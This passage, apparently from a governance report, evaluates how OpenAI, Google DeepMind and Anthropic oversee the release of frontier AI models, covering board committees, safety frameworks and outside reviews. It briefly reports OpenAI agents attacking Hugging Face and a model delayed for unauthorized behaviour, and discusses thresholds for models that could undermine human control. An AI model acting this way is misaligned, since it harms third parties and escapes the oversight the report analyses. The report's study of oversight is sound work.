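|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented roles and authority | Met | The framework identifies who advises, who decides and who can reverse a decision, though the SAG's members are not public |
| 2. An executive who owns risk decisions | Met | The CEO or his designee accepts the residual risk; the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose which of them approved a given model |
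| 4. Testing managed separately from development | Partly met | The leaders for the main risk areas report to the head of safety, but the framework does not require this, and SAG members may be judging their own teams' work |
| 5. Effective challenge | Unclear | Leadership appoints the SAG and can bypass it, and no public case shows its advice stopping or delaying a release |
| 6. Conflicts of interest countered | Not met in the published framework | No rule covers recusal, financial interests or pay linked to a launch |
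| 7. Protected reporting channels | Partly met | Any employee can report a violation and OpenAI promises to investigate, but the framework leaves the protections to another policy and has no separate route for complaints about leadership |

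## OpenAI's board safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still stop the release. The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It started as an advisory panel that included the chief executive. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed the committee's current powers in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

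### From advisory panel to independent committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, with the first set due in 90 days. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was helping to review decisions for which he was responsible. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June.

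After the 90-day review, the panel recommended an independent committee, and Altman left the panel. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair in September 2024, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. But OpenAI's announcement, quoted by The Verge Today, gave it oversight of launches "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat. It was unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the other directors disagreed.

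In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board. The SSC stayed with the nonprofit, and the committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. Kolter, who is still the chair, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors of both organizations that month. If all three have also stayed on the committee, it has five members.

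### Approving a release and halting one

The committee's powers are clearest in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the company and the Foundation also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

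A right to approve launches is stronger than a power to halt them. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, plans to launch its model on a Friday, and on Thursday its safety committee is still waiting for the results of the second hacking trial. If the launch needs the committee's approval, it has to wait. If the committee can only halt a launch, the model goes out on Friday unless the directors meet and agree on an order first. At OpenAI, an approval right would also make up for a weakness in the Preparedness Framework, which lets leadership go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

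However, OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority, or publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The MOU gives the SSC oversight of model development and deployment but mentions halting only in connection with releases, so it is uncertain whether the committee could stop a training run or a dangerous internal test.

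On paper, the SSC has good access to information. The Preparedness Framework lets it require reports from leadership, and the MOU entitles Kolter to everything the company's directors receive about safety. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this provision to ask for engineers to repeat a doubtful test.

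The board can reverse leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but this power does not belong specifically to the SSC. OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, before it had two boards, and has not clarified which board holds the power. The SSC hardly needs it before a launch, because it can halt the release. After a launch, the SSC could presumably demand new safeguards, but the MOU does not explicitly let it order a withdrawal.

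The committee's role in writing the rules is also limited. OpenAI presents material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC "for oversight", while its legal department manages the process. Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The SSC's approval right may extend to changes to OpenAI's framework, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the contract.

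### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had influence over OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and both officials let the revised plan proceed on conditions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained.

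The concession that matters most for dangerous models requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same restriction covers the SSC's decisions.

Anthropic's directors, who must also weigh stockholders' interests, could count $400 million in lost sales as a reason not to delay a model. OpenAI's directors may not count that loss for its own sake. They could still argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Both arguments concern the mission, so the directors could still decide against a delay under the rule.

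The MOU's wording also applies to directors, while the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to accept a model's residual risk. Altman is both chief executive and a director, but if he designated a manager who was not on the board, the wording would not clearly bind that manager.

Several other concessions support the committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, had to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI also promised California that most of the company's directors would be independent, and that directors who serve on both boards would take annual training on their duties to each.

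### Who can enforce the promises

Bonta's office and the nonprofit are the only parties to the MOU, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes between them. Employees and members of the public apparently cannot sue under the MOU. The Foundation could enforce its own contract with the company, but most of the directors who would decide whether to do so also sit on the company's board.

The MOU does not let the attorney general halt a model himself. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* that both attorneys general could intervene if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release, because the nonprofit's directors owe legal duties to its mission. An attorney general would need evidence of the commercial motive, and would probably get it only after the model was in use.

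OpenAI must arrange for Bonta's office to meet with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter. The MOU does not require anyone from the SSC to attend. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but it can replace the committee's members without notice, which could weaken the committee while leaving all its formal powers in place.

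The nonprofit's control of the company is not permanent either, because it depends on a special class of stock that the Foundation's board may give up. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. That is enough time to prepare a court challenge, but the notice does not give the state a veto. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, so whether the nonprofit's control can last may soon matter in practice.

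Both attorneys general have investigated OpenAI since its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. Delaware had also served one by the start of November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

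Bonta has also sued the Foundation and the company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the regular meetings have not given his office the information it needs. The lawsuit makes the threat of enforcement more credible, but it may not settle what the concessions about the SSC mean.

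### The September 2026 compliance review

Almost a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. The reviewers, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, are not neutral, since they still consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but their findings were fairly restrained. They rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumed compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three, and did not declare any definitely broken.

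These are the ratings that bear most directly on the SSC:

| Commitment | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter has testified that it requested delays |
| The SSC stays with the nonprofit and has an approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee remains there, but the contract is not public |
| The chair has no seat on the company's board and can observe its meetings | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains in the role |
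| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The year's safety incidents |
| The company supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Most directors have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Nobody had filled the role when the review appeared |

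The rating on the mission-only rule is the least persuasive. The reviewers infer from the Hugging Face attack and the warnings before it that OpenAI may not be putting safety first. But a bad safety decision does not show that directors were thinking about profit. They may have made an honest mistake, or nobody may have told them about the problem. The reviewers acknowledge they do not know whether the SSC heard of the earlier failures.

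Their criticism about staff is stronger. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the Foundation's known hires work on grants and general operations. Without analysts of its own, the committee has to rely on the people it oversees to explain a disputed test, unless it uses its right to demand resources. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd way to describe an organization whose committee can overrule the company on safety, though it may fairly describe who does the daily work.

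Christiano's appointment on 9 September resolved the question of the second director, at least under Delaware's wording. California's MOU refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which, read literally, might have required an existing director to leave the company's board. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, which is highly critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but objects that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now outside the company's board.

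OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the review. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and that the appointment built on its commitments to the attorneys general. It did not mention staff for the SSC. A year earlier, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not responded to a request for details on how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

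### Two formal requests for delay

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted by Not For Private Gain). He added that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed releases, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever done so.

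Kolter's account is better evidence of effective challenge than anything public about Anthropic's board and trust or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. He described several instances of influence, which is the kind of evidence the 2011 bank guidance calls for. His account also suggests that the SSC reviews models before release, which Anthropic's board is not guaranteed to do.

In the quoted testimony, Kolter did not identify the models or explain what worried the committee and what OpenAI changed. A delay could mean a two-day wait for a missing report or a two-month redesign of a safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that its requests have so far required them to give up little.

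A later delay is better documented, but nobody has publicly attributed it to the SSC. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because its greater persistence had to be balanced against unauthorized behavior. The committee may have been involved, or staff may have caught the problem before the directors had to, which would suggest that the earlier stages of review were working.

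There is therefore no public case of the SSC delaying or changing a named model. The committee may still have intervened, since OpenAI could move a launch date without telling anyone why. But outsiders cannot tell what level of risk leads the directors to object, or whether they would hold out against a determined chief executive. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its mission and could list the SSC's interventions there without revealing technical secrets.

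OpenAI meets the board oversight test (test 3). Its dedicated committee reviews models before release, has the authority to stop them and has used its influence to delay some. This goes well beyond what NIST's Playbook suggests.

The committee partly meets the standard for effective challenge (test 5). It has formal authority and a record of delays, and two of its members, Kolter and Christiano, can question a safety evaluation in technical detail. Christiano also seems willing to be unpopular. On the day he joined, he estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years was 15%. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

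The committee may not hear everything it needs to, and its part-time directors may not have time to look for what they have missed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies, that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three were defending their own conduct, and OpenAI may see the matter differently. But if they are right about the fear, the committee could lose its best source of information about a flawed test, since Kolter can ask for more data only when he has some reason to think it is missing.

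### Commercial ties on the two boards

OpenAI partly meets the test on conflicts of interest (test 6). The mission-only rule directly addresses commercial pressure, and neither Kolter nor Christiano has a duty as a director to the company's stockholders. Christiano also advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the Foundation disclosed that he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

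D'Angelo's position is more difficult because he runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he also owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the MOU. A delayed model could affect either business. He may be fair-minded, and customers can have good reasons to want a safe product. But Not For Private Gain found no published details of OpenAI's conflict of interest policy, so outsiders cannot check whether he has to step aside from any decision. Not For Private Gain listed no similar ties for Kolter, Nakasone or Seligman, so the SSC is less conflicted than the Foundation's board as a whole.

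The Foundation has its own financial interest. In October 2025 it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this bonus could lead the SSC to favor speed. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, so it would tempt them less than stock would tempt an executive, but a director who wants to fund medical research might still find a profitable launch attractive.

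Stockholders can also put pressure on some members, because a two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could lose their company seats this way but would keep their Foundation seats. Kolter and Christiano are not on the company's board. The Foundation could protect the committee further by moving the other three off that board, or by publishing the rules on when a member with a business interest must withdraw.

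## Google DeepMind's councils and launch review

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves the release of new models. Google mentions the forum in a general progress report but not in its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Under the FSF, an "appropriate governance function" must accept a dangerous model's residual risk, but Google does not identify that function. Outsiders therefore have to work out who decides from several documents. They also have to look beyond Google DeepMind, because it is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has its own board.

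### What the framework requires

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, appears to be the newest. It has two kinds of threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL), new in this version, is lower and covers significant but not severe harm.

When a model reaches either level, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. At a CCL they also write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Google may release the model outside the company only after the governance function determines that the residual risk is acceptable.

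Models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control also need this approval before a high-risk internal deployment, such as automating research or building Google's own security infrastructure. The previous version covered "large scale" internal deployments. The new wording makes sense because a few researchers' use of a model can be more dangerous than thousands of employees using it to summarize meetings. But size is easier to check than risk, and Google does not specify who decides whether a use is high-risk.

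Google does not need the governance function's approval to continue developing a model, or to release one that is below every threshold, because the framework treats such a model's risk as acceptable. The finding that a model is below the threshold therefore matters as much as any later approval, and Google does not say who makes it. At Larkfield, the invented company, the head of training kept a model below the threshold by leaving out the second hacking trial. Under the FSF, the same omission would mean nobody had to accept the residual risk. The launch review would presumably still happen, but with an incomplete report.

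Google may also justify a release by arguing that its model adds little risk because a rival's public model is equally open to misuse and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its trust when such reasoning plays a major role, and OpenAI has to publicly acknowledge using it. Google's FSF includes neither requirement.

The governance section is three sentences long. Google writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" and that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". These responsibilities include legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalation. Google names no person, post or committee, and does not say who can block a deployment.

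### The forum and the three councils

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a Launch Review forum that reviews Google's model launches and "approves model releases". Applications that use those models go through separate reviews. The description does not give the forum's chair, members or voting rules, or connect it to the FSF's governance function. The two may be the same body, or one of the councils may accept the risk before the forum approves the launch. Because the forum handles launches, it might not review a model that only Google's researchers use, so internal deployments could follow another route.

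Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described two of the councils in March 2026. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises the teams involved. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with very broad abilities. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that this council makes recommendations on safety measures.

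The AGI Futures Council is more senior, with members from Google's top management and Alphabet's board. It advises both groups on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and international standards.

| Body | Chair | Remit | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Releases of Google DeepMind's models | Decides |
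| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility (March 2026) | Research, projects and collaborations | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 of the FSF |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist (March 2026) | Extreme risks from future AGI | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 of the FSF |
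| AGI Futures Council | Not named | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Advises |

All three named chairs are senior executives of the laboratory. Ibrahim helps to run the organization whose work her council reviews, and Legg co-founded it. This matters less than Jared Kaplan's double role at Anthropic, because Kaplan approves Risk Reports while these councils mainly advise. A conflict of interest would do the most harm if it involved the chair of the Launch Review forum. The laboratory would be approving its own work if the head of model development chaired the forum, whereas a risk officer from elsewhere in Google would make the arrangement stronger than Anthropic's.

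### The named bodies in each version of the framework

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had no section on governance and no approving body. It listed Legg, King and Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, in the acknowledgements as leaders of the project but gave them no duties.

Google was most specific in February 2025, in version 2.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold, an early warning that the model might soon reach a CCL. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to review and approve the plan, and Google gave the RSC, the AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. The AGI Safety Council also had to review periodically how the company was carrying out the framework. Google could still choose among the bodies, but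 readers knew which ones might be involved.

Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dropped the governance section and assigned approval of safety cases to an unnamed governance function. Version 3.1 restored the section but left out the names.

| Version | Bodies named as approvers | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | No approval procedure |
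| 2.0 (February 2025) | Two Google DeepMind councils and one Google council, as examples | Response plans, and safety cases before general release |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | None | Safety cases before any external deployment, and before large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | Residual risk before external deployments, and before high-risk internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research or undermine human control |

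Google now applies the approval to more situations but discloses less about who gives it. The first two versions also raised the possibility of pausing a model's development if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.1 has no such provision, although a model that reaches a threshold still needs adequate security before development continues.

Authority may have moved up to the parent company, which could explain the missing names. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, points out that the framework now uses "Google" where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind". Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google in 2026. If more decisions are now made outside DeepMind, its two councils may have less influence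 than they had in 2025.

### The approval of Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when version 3.0 of the framework was in force. The release shows how much of the chain outsiders can follow. Google published a model card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers the tests for severe risks. For cyberattacks, the testers considered how far the model, as part of a larger system, could cut the cost of a high-impact attack.

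| Step | Documented or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested the model against the CCLs | Documented | Google published a report on the tests with the launch |
| Outsiders examined the model | Documented | The UK AI Security Institute had early access, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode supplied assessments |
| The RSC reviewed the results | Inferred | The council's usual role in 2025 included reviewing models before launch |
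| Somebody judged the severe risks acceptable | Documented, but not who did so | Google writes that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy" |
| The Launch Review forum approved the release | Inferred | Google described this as its general practice three months later |
| An executive or director confirmed the approval | No evidence either way | Google describes no such step |

Most evidence of the RSC's role comes from other documents. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, on an image generator from the same year, the council reviews a model's performance before launch. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in December that the RSC reviews ethics and safety assessments. The council very likely saw the results for Gemini 3 Pro, the company's most important model at the time, but it may only have commented on them.

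A safety case may not have been necessary. Under version 3.0 of the FSF, the severe risk from a model that reached no CCL automatically counted as acceptable, so the framework would not have required the governance function to decide anything. The forum's approval would then have been the only formal one, and Google has never publicly tied the practice behind that approval to the FSF.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation. Under the current FSF, a later version of a model needs a full new assessment only if it has meaningfully greater capabilities and Google believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids needless repetition, but Google does not specify who makes that judgment.

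Even this much documentation is fairly new. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that April. A spokesperson said the company had finished its tests before the release and would publish more information later. The reviewers may have had all the results in time, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

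### Who manages the testers

Google keeps some testing separate from development. For Imagen 4, specialized teams designed and ran "assurance" evaluations independently of the developers. This fits MEASURE 1.3, which calls for assessors who did not build the system. However, these evaluations covered content such as material harmful to children, but not severe risks such as help with weapons. The testers may also have reported to the same managers as the developers.

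In early September 2026, DeepMind's AI responsibility team was due to move to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the team at roughly 90 people. Blueprint for Free Speech adds that they tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect users. Some team members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said the change would bring its responsibility teams closer together and strengthen their contribution to safety.

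On paper, the move brings Google closer to the separate management that NIST's Playbook suggests, because the head of the laboratory would no longer manage these testers. But testers can hardly correct a system's course if they cannot see the developers' work. Global affairs also has a reason to dislike test results that suggest Google's models are unsafe, because it assures lawmakers that they are safe. The testers would be better placed in a risk department with guaranteed access to the developers and a direct line to the chief executive.

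In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". A few months earlier, Google had been restructuring another group, Responsible Innovation. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* places that group in the compliance office of global affairs, the division that also includes Google's lobbyists.

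Google says that many teams work on AI safety, so other evaluators have probably stayed in the laboratory. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led the laboratory since August 2026, when Hassabis moved to an advisory role. He is also still Google's chief AI architect, according to the company's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Any tester inside DeepMind therefore ultimately answers to the executive responsible for building Gemini. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Global affairs presumably answers to Pichai as well. If the responsibility team and the laboratory disagreed about a model and the forum could not settle it, Pichai would be the first executive with authority over both.

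### Alphabet's directors and auditors

The AGI Futures Council is the clearest link between Alphabet's board and frontier AI. It lets some directors regularly hear about severe risks, but it deals with long-term questions and does not approve releases. A director could learn a lot there about the prospects for AGI without seeing the evidence on a model that is about to be released.

Alphabet's board may also play a part in reviewing the framework. Google promises to review the FSF at least once a year, assessing whether it is adequate and whether the company has followed it. It also promises to present the results to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could mean a committee of directors or a group of managers.

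The FSF gives no role to internal audit. Like other listed companies, Alphabet has an audit committee of independent directors, who could ask auditors to check whether staff had followed the framework. It is unclear whether the directors have ever asked for this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has an acknowledged power to halt a release.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder and an Alphabet director, has urged key AI staff to go "all in" on Gemini while Alphabet tries to catch up with its rivals, according to Cai (2026) in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. 赵 reports that the newest Gemini was already months behind schedule in August. Directors who have pressed for speed are not ideally placed to order another delay, though they can still take a safety warning seriously. Independent directors with access to the testers could balance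 the pressure for speed, if the board has given them that task.

### How staff can raise concerns

Google mentions escalation procedures in the FSF, but it does not mention a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, or any anonymity or protection from retaliation for those who do. Escalation usually means taking a problem to a more senior manager, which does not help if the problem involves that manager.

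Other channels should exist, because US law requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel. Google's general rules on misconduct may also cover the FSF. But the FSF itself does not specify where an employee should take a complaint about a suppressed test result, whereas Anthropic's policy covers this in some detail.

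In the disputes that have become public, staff relied on less formal methods. About 200 DeepMind workers, roughly 5% of staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to give up military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee says he spent months asking respected figures inside and outside the company to defend its commitment against supporting autonomous weapons, and nearly all declined. Both disputes concerned the customers for Google's AI, not the safety of a particular model, so they are weak evidence of how Google would treat a tester's warning. The responsibility team's objections in August are more relevant because they concerned the testers' own access and independence, and the company turned down their requests to transfer.

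### Is the governance section too thin?

The GovAI staff member calls the new governance section "thin" because it leaves out who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree. But the staff member welcomes the new lower thresholds and stronger security, and judges version 3.1 an improvement overall.

Google could reply that a company of its size already has legal, compliance, security and audit departments, and that a technical framework need not describe them all. Some evidence supports this. The Launch Review forum exists even though the FSF never mentions it, so a short section does not prove that the controls are weak. Google also says it has clearly defined responsibilities internally, which is GOVERN 2.1's main concern. Names also go out of date, and a list of responsible executives published in April would have needed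 revision in August.

The last point supports naming posts instead of people. The reply explains why the FSF need not repeat Google's other controls, but not why it doesn't refer to them. If the Launch Review forum is the governance function, one sentence saying so would answer the critic's main question. Google published names in version 2.0 without any obvious harm, and Anthropic and OpenAI identify their final decision-makers by post.

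General corporate controls also have a different purpose. A compliance department can confirm that staff followed a procedure, and a lawyer can warn about liability, but neither would normally judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The criticism is therefore largely right about public accountability, but less conclusive about Google's internal procedures, which may be as thorough as the company says.

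### Findings on the eight tests

| Test | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented roles and authority | Partly met | Google identifies the forum that approves releases, but not who accepts residual risk under the FSF or who can block a deployment |
| 2. An executive who owns risk decisions | Not public | Google attributes approval to a forum and an unnamed "governance function", not to an executive |
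| 3. Board oversight | Unclear | Some directors sit on an advisory council for long-term questions, but the FSF gives the board no stated part in a release |
| 4. Testing managed separately from development | Partly met | Some evaluations are independent of the developers and one large team was due to leave the laboratory, but its access is in doubt and the managers of the other testers are not public |
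| 5. Effective challenge | Unclear | Several bodies review models, but there appears to be no public case of one changing or delaying a release |
| 6. Conflicts of interest countered | Not met in the published framework | The FSF has no rule on recusal, financial interests or pay linked to a launch |
| 7. Protected reporting channels | Unclear | The FSF mentions only escalation procedures; other company policies and California law may provide more |
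| 8. Periodic review of the process | Partly met | Google reviews the FSF and its own adherence at least once a year, but no longer names the body responsible |

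## Outside reviewers and outside scores

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let outside organizations examine their models, and sometimes the evidence behind a decision to release one. Other outsiders grade the companies' published policies without special access. None of these outsiders can stop a release, so their influence depends on who reads their findings and when.

### When Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed

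Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

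GovAI called these conditions narrow and wrote that, for now, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's defense is that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of review. GovAI answered that a commitment to work with such organizations would encourage people to create them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a public or private review whether or not those conditions apply. Mowshowitz said it had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least ask for one next time.

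Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The ban on financial interests covers the reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in its hierarchy. Those individuals also cannot be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

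The reviewers receive almost the whole report, since Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements, and judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

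The weakness of these reviews is that the criticism could arrive more than a month after the decision. The board and the trust normally receive a report only after its approval. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of that and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust do theirs. That would help most when a report relies heavily on marginal risk, because the directors and trustees could then read the criticism before voting.

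Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm, for example, that the two executives received the staff's criticism before they approved a report. The check does not cover the quality of the approved assessment. This check and the company's own regular reviews together largely meet the test on periodic review of the process (test 8), though the RSP does not specify who must correct any failures the third party finds.

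### What METR disputed

METR began reviewing part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on 6 March 2026. It sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The summary METR (2026) published is dated 8 May, nine weeks after the review began.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not agree with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. The survey of 16 employees asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and 45% would have given the same answer.

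Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that following up only with the employees who saw more risk could bias the result.

METR also disputed one step in Anthropic's argument, that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that partial automation might be enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if models ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction.

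METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The review did have an effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and wrote a second version to match, though it still advised readers to use the original. However, the correction changed a document about a model that was already on sale.

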